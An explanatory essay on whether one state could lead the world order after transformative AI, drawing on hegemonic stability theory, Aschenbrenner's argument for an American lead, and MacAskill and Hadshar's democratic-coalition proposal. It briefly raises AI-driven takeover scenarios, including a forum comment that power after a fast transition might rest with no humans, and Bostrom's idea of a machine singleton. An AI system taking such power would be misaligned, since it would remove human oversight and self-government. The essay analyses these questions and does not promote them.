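# Hegemonic Leadership of the International Order by a Single State after Transformative AI

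## What hegemonic leadership means and what advanced AI might change

In international relations, hegemony is the position of a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules among states that remain formally independent. Hegemonic leadership is the use of that position, with some consent from other states, to maintain common rules and pay for things that benefit every country. Scholars began debating hegemony in the 1970s, when most of them thought American dominance was in decline. *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, an overview of the research, calls that perception incorrect. Artificial intelligence has revived the subject. If AI can do most of the work that people do, including scientific research and military planning, a country that leads in AI might become far stronger than its rivals.

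Suppose one country builds better AI than anyone else, keeps its lead, and over some years comes to hold most of the world's economic and military power. Its constitution still works, so judges rule against the government and governments lose elections. It annexes nobody. It offers other states an arrangement in which they keep their own laws and borders, while it protects those borders, enforces treaties and pays for things like eradicating diseases. Could this happen, and would it be good? Such a state would be much more dominant than the United States was in 2006, when it produced about a quarter of the world's output and accounted for 46 percent of its military spending, according to figures collected in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009).

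Most writers on AI assume that the leading state would be the United States. But at most one party could win a race to build AI far beyond human ability, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and the winner might not be American.

### Hegemony and the words near it

The terms "hegemon", "empire", "unipole", "world government" and "singleton" mean different things, but people often use them interchangeably when they discuss a single state leading the international order. This causes a good deal of the disagreement about AI and world order.

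Unipolarity is a distribution of power. Ikenberry and colleagues define a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the world's capabilities and also excels in every component of them, which are population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. A system is unipolar when one state is plainly in a class by itself. The imagined state would be a unipole whether it helped, bullied or ignored other countries. A lead in AI would not be enough by this definition, because the state would first have to turn that lead into factories, armies and wealth.

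Hegemony is a relationship that begins when other states follow the rules a strong state sets, and strength alone does not guarantee that they will. Ikenberry and colleagues even suggest that a lone superpower may have less influence over middle-sized countries than it had during the Cold War, because those countries no longer need its protection from a common enemy. According to *Hegemony studies 3.0*, a more recent account of the field, states also use the international order and quarrel over it for their own purposes, rather than simply obeying the hegemon's rules.

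An empire controls how other countries are governed internally. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, put rule through local intermediaries at the centre of empire, with a distinctive bargain between the core and each periphery, though in ordinary speech the word suggests direct rule by governors and garrisons. The imagined state could therefore become an empire without moving a border. It would be one if the ministers of a nominally independent country held their posts because the leading state wanted them there, and followed that state's instructions on schools and taxes. In such a system, divide and rule replaces the balance of power. Nexon and Wright judged the United States to be less imperial overall than during the Cold War, although its material lead over other states had grown since then.

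Under hegemonic leadership, other countries keep their own final authority, at least in law. Under a world government, there would be no foreign states left to lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes such a government as all humankind united under one common political authority. A leading state could create one by conquering the others, or by merging with them all into a world republic whose parliament could outvote the leading state's own citizens.

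The widest of these terms is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and in principle so would a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. The imagined state would become a singleton once it had those two abilities, and it seems this could happen while every other country still had a flag and a seat at the United Nations. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving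 people alone. A very restrained hegemon and a very discreet singleton might look the same from the outside, but they would differ in what would happen if another country seriously tried to defy them.

### Two meanings of "constrained"

Supporters of hegemonic leadership usually want the leader to be a constrained state, which can refer to limits on its power at home or on its conduct toward foreigners. Domestic limits come from courts, elections, a legislature that controls money, and a press that can embarrass ministers. Limits on its conduct toward foreigners may come from treaties, international institutions, or the state's inability to do what it wants.

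According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant argued in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace that every state should have a republican constitution, with representative institutions and the rule of law. He expected such states to go to war less readily, but he did not think this was sufficient, so he also called for a federation among the republics to secure the freedom of each. He preferred that federation to a merger under one power that had overruled the rest.

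A state can face limits on its power at home without facing them abroad. The United States had independent courts and regular elections throughout its dispute with some of its allies over the International Criminal Court, the permanent tribunal for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. Ikenberry and colleagues interpret the dispute as weaker states trying to constrain the strongest one while it tried to stay free. The American constitution did not settle it in the allies' favour. Foreigners don't vote in the leading state's elections, and in many matters they can't sue in its courts. Conversely, a dictatorship whose neighbours have nuclear weapons is under little restraint at home but a great deal abroad.

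The external and domestic limits on a leading state also affect each other. Ikenberry and colleagues argue that the Soviet threat disciplined American foreign policy by making leaders cautious, since mistakes could be fatal, and by making interest groups defer to the national interest. After the Soviet collapse, they argue, leaders had more room to take risks and to manipulate the public about threats. If they are right, a state that outgrew all its rivals through AI would lose an external limit, and its domestic limits would weaken too. The evidence for this is thin because it comes mostly from one country over two decades.

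### Why anyone would want a leader

Ten households live on an unlit private lane. A street lamp would cost 400 dollars a year and be worth 100 dollars a year to each household, or 1,000 dollars in total, so it is worth having. Yet any household that bought it alone would lose 300 dollars a year. Each would rather wait for the others to pay, since it would get the light either way, so the lane may well stay dark. The lamp is a public good because nobody on the lane can be kept from its light and one person's use of it leaves no less for the others. The temptation to let others pay is called the free-rider problem.

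A global public good is the same thing on the scale of countries. Once a disease is eradicated, every country is safe from it, including those that contributed nothing to the campaign. No authority above the states can tax them to pay for such a good, so they are in the same position as the ten households.

If a hotel opens at the end of the lane and the light is worth 600 dollars a year to it, the hotel will buy the lamp by itself and still come out 200 dollars ahead. This is the intuition behind hegemonic stability theory, the view that cooperation among states needs a dominant state that gains enough from order to carry much of the burden of maintaining it. But a hotel large enough to own the lane could instead light only its own entrance, or send the neighbours the bill. Ikenberry and colleagues accordingly derive two opposite predictions about a lone superpower. One is that it will supply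 more public goods, because it has the means and the widest interest in order. The other is that it will supply fewer, because nobody can make it carry the burden. They report Mastanduno's finding that in the world economy the dominant state tends to be both "system maker and privilege taker".

Some of the goods that people credit to hegemons are not strictly public, because the leader can exclude countries from them. It can shut a country out of an open trading system or a military alliance, though it could hardly deny one the benefits of a world without smallpox. Because the leader can bargain with access to excludable goods, they are easier both to supply and to abuse.

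### What AI might change

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The three could arrive at different times, and AI could be transformative without being superintelligent.

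The possibility of an intelligence explosion makes this question urgent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. AI systems that can do research act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which do still more research. But discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Economists express the balance between these two effects as a number, *r*. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. After full automation and with no other bottleneck, values like these would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half.

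Those conditions are demanding. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics, say the estimates are very uncertain and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might stop the process. They also say automation has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think it is getting close. According to Anthropic figures they quote, the share of the company's research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent within a few months of 2026.

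The speed matters for relations between states because it could turn a small lead into a large one. If six months brings the progress that used to take five years, two countries six months apart might no longer be near equals. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to permit complete world domination. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests that a project with such a lead might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The note calls this list speculative. It also argues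 that such a project could become a de facto world government.

A decisive strategic advantage is an ability that a state could have and never use, and hegemony does not require it. But it would change what hegemony means. International relations scholars call the ordinary condition of states anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above them, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a decisive advantage as a possible passage from anarchy to hierarchy. Earlier leaders needed allies, bases and customers. A state that could do without all of them would not need other states' consent, even if it still asked for it.

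All of this is conjecture, including the milder version in which one state stays far ahead for decades. No AI-based hegemony has existed, and Ikenberry and colleagues observe that even ordinary unipolarity has been too rare for systematic comparison of cases. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI, treats the technical possibility of a decisive strategic advantage as deeply uncertain. It adds that even if such an advantage is impossible, foreign governments may be alarmed enough by the prospect to accept a risk of nuclear war if they think their sovereignty is at stake.

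### What the hopeful view has to assume

The hopeful view is that a constitutional state could come out of all this as a benevolent leader. It takes for granted that a state would be in charge of the AI at all. A commenter on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on the forum LessWrong about whether AI will produce a hegemon, objected that after a fast transition the power might well lie with the company that built the system, or with no human beings. If a state does hold it, five further things have to be true:

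1. The lead in AI turns into economic and military dominance, and the dominance lasts.
2. Rivals do not prevent this by catching up, by sabotage or by war.
3. The constitution of the leading state survives the change, in practice as well as on paper.
4. The state accepts limits on its conduct toward other countries and keeps to them when it would gain by breaking them.
5. It then actually upholds international law and pays for global public goods.

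The hopeful view depends on all five steps. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. These figures are illustrative, but someone can find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

The claims are also in tension. Others have a better chance of stopping a weak leader. The LessWrong post describes a race between a state reaching "escape velocity", the point at which its power sustains itself, and threatened states recognising the danger and combining against it. On this reasoning, a ten-year transition would be much less likely to produce a hegemon than a sudden one. But the stronger the leader, the less anyone outside can hold it to its promises. The hopeful view requires a state that is strong enough to enforce rules on everyone else, yet unable or unwilling to exempt itself.

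People who disagree about hegemonic leadership after AI mostly dispute different claims on the list. Economists who expect a lead to erode, and strategists who expect nuclear weapons to protect the weaker side, doubt that the dominance would happen. Advocates of a coalition of democracies tend to accept that it might, but worry about any one state's constitution and promises. They think several governments sharing the project could check each other. Opponents of hegemony in any form often think that no promise from such a power could be very reliable. Some of them would object even if every claim on the list were true, because other countries would still live under a power that could interfere with them whenever it chose.

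The list also helps show how much depends on the leader being American. If China held the same position, the claims about dominance and rivals would barely change, since computing power and missiles work the same way whoever controls them. The claim about the constitution would no longer apply, because the Chinese leadership faces neither competitive national elections nor courts that can overrule it. Only other constraints could hold a dominant China to its commitments, such as its interest in having willing trading partners or whatever power other states still had to resist.

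## The case for one leading state

The argument that the world needs a leading state began as an explanation of the Great Depression. Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped design the Marshall Plan of American aid to Europe after 1945, published *The World in Depression* in 1973. He thought the slump that began in 1929 became so deep and lasted so long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Britain had done so until 1913, and the United States by then had the means to take over. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his diagnosis of "British inability and United States unwillingness".

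### What nobody did between the wars

Kindleberger's stabilising country has three tasks. It keeps its market fairly open to distress goods, which foreign producers must sell at almost any price because demand has collapsed. It makes long-term loans abroad, and lends more in bad times. In a panic, it lends cash against assets that other lenders no longer accept, so that sound banks don't fail along with unsound ones.

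The United States did roughly the opposite on all three counts, as Kindleberger's later essay *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) describes. Its stock market boom drew in money that would otherwise have gone abroad, which hurt borrowers such as Germany, Australia and Argentina. New foreign bond issues fell to 80 million dollars in the third quarter of 1929, and their recovery the next year was brief. In June 1930 the Hawley-Smoot Act raised American tariffs, and more than forty countries retaliated. Then in May 1931 a financial collapse in Austria spread to Germany, Britain and Japan, and back to the United States. The new Bank for International Settlements tried to organise rescue loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe, and neither the United States nor France stepped in.

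Britain had behaved differently when it was dominant. Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, reports Kindleberger's view that British emergency lending substantially moderated the crises of 1825, 1836, 1847, 1866 and 1907.

Kindleberger wanted one country in charge, rather than a committee, partly because it could act faster. An emergency lender may have to act within hours, and he thought the International Monetary Fund made decisions too slowly. But he saw a leading state as a second-best solution, though one with historical precedent, and he preferred the words "leadership" and "responsibility" to "hegemony". Of the good outcomes he could imagine, he found international institutions with real authority the most attractive but perhaps the least likely.

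The evidence is thin for such a large claim. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz explained the same depression mainly by American monetary policy, which does not depend on the absence of a hegemon. Gilpin, who helped develop the theory, concedes that nobody can prove or disprove it with only two hegemonic systems to study, Britain's and America's.

### What the leader gets out of it

Kindleberger's leader seems rather public-spirited, whereas in the political scientist Robert Gilpin's account, strong states make rules because they benefit from them. In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) assumes that the aims of a political institution mainly reflect the interests of its more powerful members.

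The leading state benefits from its position in several ways. It earns seigniorage, the profit from issuing money, because foreigners who want to hold its currency give it real goods in exchange for something that costs almost nothing to produce. It can also borrow cheaply. Webb and Krasner (1989) observed in *Hegemonic stability theory* that the United States was the only country able to borrow substantial amounts from foreigners in its own currency. The leader can also use access to its large market to reward friendly governments and punish unfriendly ones.

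Webb and Krasner also distinguish two versions of the theory. In Kindleberger's version, every country gains from an open and stable economy, and the only difficulty is getting someone to pay for it. In Gilpin and Krasner's version, states also worry about who gains more, because a trading partner that grows faster today may be a stronger enemy in twenty years. Two evenly matched rivals may therefore refuse a deal that would make both richer. A state that is far ahead can accept the deal because even a large gain for the other side would not endanger it.

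This second version seems more useful for thinking about AI. A country a few months ahead of its rival would have strong reasons to keep its discoveries to itself. If it were decades ahead, it could give away medicines, crop varieties and perhaps older AI systems without worrying much about what the recipients did with them, though it might still choose not to.

Gilpin argued that a dominant state can produce a liberal economic order only if it is committed to open markets and the other major powers want them too, since it can encourage those powers but cannot compel them. If the leader lacked that commitment, he expected something closer to an empire, such as the Soviet bloc. A dominant China could have the same financial interest in stability as a dominant United States and still write very different rules.

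### When a state will pay alone

Much of this argument draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that a group is most likely to get a public good when one member gains enough from it to pay for it alone, as the hotel did with the street lamp. Olson called such a group "privileged".

Suppose a global public good costs 100 and is worth 300 to the world as a whole, and that each country's benefit follows its share of world output. A state with 25 percent of output gains 75. If it pays the whole bill it loses 25, so it won't pay alone, even though the world would be better off by 200. A state with 50 percent gains 150, and after paying the bill it is still 50 ahead. It pays, and everyone else gets the other 150 for free. The switch comes where the state's own benefit equals the cost:

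300 × share = 100, so share = 1/3.

More generally, the threshold is the good's cost divided by its worldwide benefit. A good that costs 100 and yields 1,000 needs a state with only 10 percent of world output, a share that both the United States and China already exceed. One that yields 120 needs a state with 83 percent. If a state's share grew from 25 to 50 percent, it would start paying for goods worth between two and four times their cost. On this reasoning, hegemony brings a real gain, but only for goods in that range, because the state would already have paid for more valuable ones and less valuable ones would still go unsupplied.

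The example also rests on several assumptions:

- The good is all or nothing, so that a state cannot buy a quarter of it.
- Benefits really do follow output. A malaria vaccine would be worth most to countries with a small share of it.
- The leader cares about its own gain and does not mind that rivals gain as well.
- Countries cannot agree to split the bill.

The argument depends most on the last of these. Three states with 25 percent each would together gain 225 from the good, and could pay 33 apiece. Duncan Snidal and Robert Keohane based their objections to the theory largely on the possibility that states could share the payment in this way, and those objections are part of the case against any hegemon. Two states with 40 percent each would both be above the threshold, which also creates a problem. Either would pay if it had to, but each would prefer to wait for the other.

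Even where the leader does pay, it may be bad at making others behave. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen 1987) models two countries with fixed exchange rates. Either can devalue its currency, which makes its exports cheaper and takes output from the other, but the disruption hurts both in proportion to their size. If each devaluation does 100 of damage and shifts 20 of output, a country with 10 percent of the world economy gains 20 and bears 10 of the damage, so it devalues. The country with the other 90 percent could devalue in return and recover its 20, but it would bear 90 of the new damage, so it does nothing. Two countries of equal size would each bear 50 to gain 20, so neither would devalue.

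In this model, the leader keeps the rules and smaller states break them. Eichengreen concludes that similarly sized countries would form the most stable system, which is close to the opposite of what the theory's supporters expect. A supporter could reply that the model gives the leader only one weapon, which mostly hurts the leader. A real hegemon can withhold things it controls, such as loans, access to its market or military protection. If AI gave the leader technologies that other countries badly wanted and could not make themselves, the leader would have more to withhold.

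### Which goods one state can supply

Olson's arithmetic treats all public goods alike, but the economist Scott Barrett showed in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that how countries produce a good matters a great deal. Some goods need only a single best effort. Others depend on the weakest link, the country that does least. A third kind, which Barrett calls aggregate effort, depends on the total of what all countries do.

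Defence against asteroids is a single-best-effort good. In 2022 an American spacecraft called DART struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. If an asteroid threatened the Earth, one successful deflection would protect every country, and a second would add nothing. Vaccine design is similar, because once one laboratory has found a design and its owner has published it, everyone else can use it. Concentrated power helps a lot with such goods, because a state with half of the world's output and most of its research capacity would have the motive and the ability to do the work alone. AI that automated research would also make such discoveries cheaper, which would lower the threshold in Olson's example. If the cost fell from 100 to 20, a state with 7 percent of world output would pay.

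Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because it succeeds only if every country succeeds. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and until then every other country had to guard against the virus. A leading state can pay for vaccines and send doctors, but it can't make up for a failure in one country by trying harder in another. If 190 countries each have an independent 99 percent chance of finishing their part, the chance that all of them finish is only about 15 percent. The obstacle is often a civil war or a population that distrusts foreign vaccinators. Better AI might help find outbreaks or plan deliveries, but vaccinators would still need to be let in.

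Limiting greenhouse gas emissions depends on aggregate effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A state that made up half of the world economy would have a strong reason to cut its own emissions, because it would suffer much of the damage, but it would not directly control other countries' emissions. It might do better by inventing a source of clean energy so cheap that other countries adopted it to save money. This would turn part of the problem into a single-best-effort one, and it is probably the most promising way for a leader in AI to help with climate change without coercion.

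The hopeful view of a benevolent leader is strongest for inventions and weakest for anything that requires every country to comply. A very powerful state could try to force the last few countries to comply, but it would then be relying on coercion rather than generosity.

### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

Other states will follow a leader only if they find it useful and believe it won't turn on them later. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is the best-known account of how a leader might reassure them.

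Ikenberry studied the settlements after major wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Such a war leaves one state far stronger than the rest. That state can use its power to take what it wants, withdraw, or build an order that others will accept. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so the leader offers to work through institutions that limit what it can do, such as alliances with joint planning or organisations with voting rules. In return, the weaker states join and comply. The leader gives up some of what it could have seized immediately, but avoids having to force everyone to obey.

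A leading state that restrains itself also benefits later, when it is weaker. For example, a state might expect to be dominant for twenty years and ordinary for the next twenty. If it bullies others, it gains 100 a year while it is strong, then 20 a year after it weakens and the others tear up its rules, for a total of 2,400. If it restrains itself, its rules survive and it gains 70 a year throughout, for a total of 2,800. Restraint is therefore better for the state, provided it cares enough about the later years. But if its dominance never ends, bullying gains it more. This is a serious problem for applying Ikenberry's argument to AI, and it is part of the question of whether a dominant state could bind itself toward others.

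Rules may outlast the power of the state that backs them because maintaining an institution is easier than creating one. Kindleberger, quoted by Gilpin, gives the example of the World Health Organization, which took eighty years to set up and get working, although every country plainly gained from controlling disease.

The period after 1970 offers a partial test of hegemonic stability theory, whose founders had warned that the world economy would become more closed and less stable as the United States declined. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of the output of the OECD, the club of rich market economies, had fallen from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, yet international trade kept growing faster than output. An admirer of Ikenberry would credit international institutions. But in Webb and Krasner's figures the American share stopped falling after the early 1970s, so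 perhaps the United States never became weak enough to test the theory.

Ikenberry thought that democracies could make this kind of bargain more believable. Their governments argue in public, so foreigners can see policy changes coming. Foreign governments can also lobby ministries and legislators, which gives them some say in decisions that affect them. And a commitment that has passed through a legislature and the courts usually takes time to undo. A dictator may be sincere, but outsiders can't check, and he can change his mind overnight.

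The political scientist David Lake reaches a similar conclusion by another route in a chapter that Ikenberry introduces in *Power, order, and change in world politics*. Lake notes that open coercion is quite rare in international relations and concludes that states mostly comply with the rules because they accept the leader's authority. He argues that liberal democracies are better at establishing this authority because their constitutions limit the abuse of power. This may explain some of the success of British and American leadership, though both countries were also very rich, and it is hard to separate the two causes with so few cases. The argument also depends on democratic governments acting slowly, because a foreign government has less reason to rely on a commitment that a president can abandon by signing a letter.

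### The version with AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for American leadership in AI in his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He usually speaks of a coalition of democracies, which he thinks the United States has to lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives such a coalition a larger role than Aschenbrenner does.

He argues first that billions of automated scientists and engineers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, he says, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years over an Iraqi army of similar size. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He adds that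 it might even let the leading state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, though many strategists would dispute this.

He argues from this that a longer lead would make AI development safer. Building AI systems much smarter than people is dangerous, and at some point the builders may need to stop for six months, or to move much of their computing power into alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people intend. He calls using a lead this way "cashing in the lead". A country two years ahead could do it and still be first, while a country two months ahead would feel that it had to rush.

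This part of the argument is stronger than it may look, because it doesn't depend on American virtue. Any country with a long lead, including a China two years ahead, could slow down and still stay ahead. But the leader must know how far ahead it is and be able to act in a coordinated way. If several American companies were racing one another, none could pause without falling behind the others, even with a national lead over China, unless the government stepped in.

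Aschenbrenner rejects the alternative of an international treaty on AI safety because he thinks each side would expect the other to cheat. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build some would gain a huge advantage. He thinks AI would resemble the second case, because a few months of secret progress could be decisive.

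He instead proposes that the United States negotiate from strength. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In exchange, they would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the most dangerous technology. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which gave countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. He says that American military power ultimately backed this regime and that no other path has been shown to work.

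The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is not a very close precedent, because the Soviet Union negotiated it alongside the United States. It is at least as good an example of cooperation between heavily armed rivals as of leadership by one state. Non-proliferation is also what Barrett calls a weakest-link good. If one careless government lets terrorists obtain an AI system that can design a plague, everyone else's caution may be wasted. A leader's money helps least with this kind of good, so the scheme would depend heavily on inspection and force. China would also have to believe the promise of non-interference just when it was least able to punish a breach.

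Aschenbrenner trusts the United States with this position because it is a democracy. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he supports a system that can correct its mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could use loyal robots to police the population and might never lose power. This argument favors a constitutional state as leader, but only if its constitution survives.

### American policy since 2025

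The American government has since adopted the goal of dominance, but only part of the reasoning behind it. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, partly to keep them from turning to rivals.

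The export plan resembles the kind of leadership Gilpin described, since it uses access to something valuable to align other countries with the leader, and it also earns money. But neither document proposes anything like Aschenbrenner's bargain with adversaries or the institutional limits on American power that Ikenberry describes. These papers mostly present dominance as something the United States should have, and other countries benefit largely through trade.

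Some people who accept Kindleberger's theory no longer think that the United States can lead. In 2012 the economist Brad DeLong, writing with Barry Eichengreen, lamented that Europe lacked a benevolent hegemon and that political dysfunction kept the United States from acting as one. In *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, written during Trump's second term, DeLong argues that the United States can no longer regain its hegemony. He cites tariffs on allies, damage to publicly funded science and the loss of talented immigrants, but above all the loss of trust, since a leader needs others to believe that it will keep its promises.

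The note is a polemic and does not cover the possible effects of a large lead in AI. Such a lead could restore the wealth and military strength that DeLong thinks the United States is losing, but it would not by itself make American promises more believable. DeLong does not expect China to take over either. He sees no Chinese equivalent of the foreign-policy elites that committed Britain to leadership in the 1860s and the United States in the 1940s, and he thinks a balance of power is more likely.

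## The case for a leading coalition of democracies

Several democracies could try to lead the international order together, so that other countries would not have to trust any one of them as much. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar develop a version of this idea for AI in Forethought's note *AGI and World Government* (2026). They describe the note as work in progress and its recommendations as weakly held. They say the risk of an AI project turning into a world government counts in favour of their design, but they don't claim that the design is the best one overall.

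### How a research project could become a government

Someone has to decide whom an AGI obeys. Developers can train it to follow written principles, but the principles will sometimes be unclear, and eventually someone will want to change them. MacAskill and Hadshar think the most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decisions. The board would then control both the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

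For a chatbot, this would be a normal business matter. After a large intelligence explosion, the same board would have a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly stopped it. It might give power back, for instance by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), but nobody could force it to. The board would be a world government in practice, even if its members had only set out to run a research project.

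Any of these steps could fail, and MacAskill and Hadshar say only that the evidence does not rule out the extreme case. A government might also take over a company that was growing too powerful. If a government ran the project, foreign countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for making chips, until it shared the weights. A coalition would be harder to threaten, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. This is a problem for the proposal, because bringing in allies weakens the outside checks on the project, so a great deal depends on whether the members can restrain one another.

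### The design and the reasons for it

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments to lead the project because corporate governance has no record of controlling political power. A company's AGI might obey the chief executive. Even if the company followed its own rules, its largest shareholders would end up in charge of the world. They also expect a government would seize a private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies. One forum reader replied that officials could capture an AGI too, since elected leaders have never had the chance to take so much power so quickly.

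A very simple model illustrates the argument for having several governments in charge of the project. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn it into an autocracy. The risk is then 20 percent with one leader in charge, but 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, if four leaders would have to conspire.

The multiplication is valid only if the leaders' ambitions are unrelated, but political movements cross borders. If there were a 5 percent chance of one authoritarian movement taking power in all four countries, the risk would be at least 5 percent, about thirty times the model's figure. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on the forum version, argued that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. Once national elections decided who ran the world, the members' politics might therefore merge into one contest with a single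 point of failure. On these numbers, a coalition would still be safer than one state, but by much less than in the model.

Proponents would admit only democracies, partly for practical reasons. The United States would have to give up a lot of power to join a global democracy, and it might go ahead alone if others insisted on one. Proponents also argue that most of the gain from sharing power comes early. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while expanding from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This argument is about representing many moral views, and it is less convincing on fairness, because the seven billion people outside would care more about having no vote than about the ratio.

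A coalition led by China could copy most of this design. But the model's 20 percent figure is a guess about democratic leaders, and autocratic partners would have little reason to resist an autocratic project.

The arrangement would be temporary, because designing a government for the world is very hard and people might do it better later with AI's help. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres.

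### What the survey found

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that a global democracy might vote for authoritarian rule. They report that 64 percent of people across 24 countries said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent. They list eight such countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

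The survey appears to be the one reported in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew asked people in 2023 about military rule and about a leader who could act "without interference from parliament or the courts", and counted anyone who called at least one of these a good system. Pew's wording is therefore stronger than the summary's. But Pew's figure for all 24 countries is 31 percent, not 64.

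Pew's figure is a median, so Sweden, at 8 percent, counts as much as India, at 85 percent. The 64 percent probably comes from weighting countries by population, since India has about two-fifths of the people in the group. If so, both figures are right, and it seems to be a coincidence that Pew's median matches the figure for the eight likely members. The difference matters for the argument because an assembly with one vote per country would look more like the 31 percent, while an electorate with one vote per person would look more like the 64 percent.

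All 24 countries surveyed hold multiparty elections, and China and Russia are not among them. The survey therefore gives a reason for leaving out India and Indonesia, but not for leaving out dictatorships. Some people in the likely member countries also accepted at least one of the two systems, including 38 percent of people under 30 in the United States and 47 percent of Britons with below-median incomes. But when Pew Research Center asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it. The highest share was 1 percent, in Greece, Israel and Spain. People may like the idea of a strong leader without wanting to abolish their parliament.

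### Counting the votes

MacAskill and Hadshar want countries to have unequal votes that stay fixed. They reject one vote per country because about a hundred small countries would each get at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. They also reject one vote per person, because after AGI a country might increase its population very fast, with digital citizens or with children from artificial wombs raised by robots, and so take over the project.

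Four invented countries show how this works. Their votes match their populations at the start, and then country D creates 1.1 billion digital citizens.

| Country | People at the start | Votes | People later | People per vote later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 million | 45 | 450 million | 10 million |
| B | 250 million | 25 | 250 million | 10 million |
| C | 200 million | 20 | 200 million | 10 million |
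| D | 100 million | 10 | 1,200 million | 120 million |

If an ordinary decision takes more than 50 votes and a major one takes 67, no country can pass anything alone. A needs one partner for an ordinary decision, and either B or both C and D for a major one. The other three have 55 votes between them, so they can outvote A on ordinary decisions but not on major ones.

After D's expansion, it has 57 percent of the population, so it would control the coalition if each person had one vote. Fixed votes prevent this, but they leave each citizen of D with a twelfth of the voting power of a citizen of A, which is a serious injustice if the digital citizens count as people. MacAskill and Hadshar admit the problem and treat it as another reason to make the first arrangement temporary.

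The example depends on no country having a majority, but under MacAskill's own plan, set out in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. The other eight founding members would be the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Major decisions, such as which principles to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. On ordinary matters, though, the US leader would not need to conspire with any other leader, so the risk in the simple model goes back up to 20 percent.

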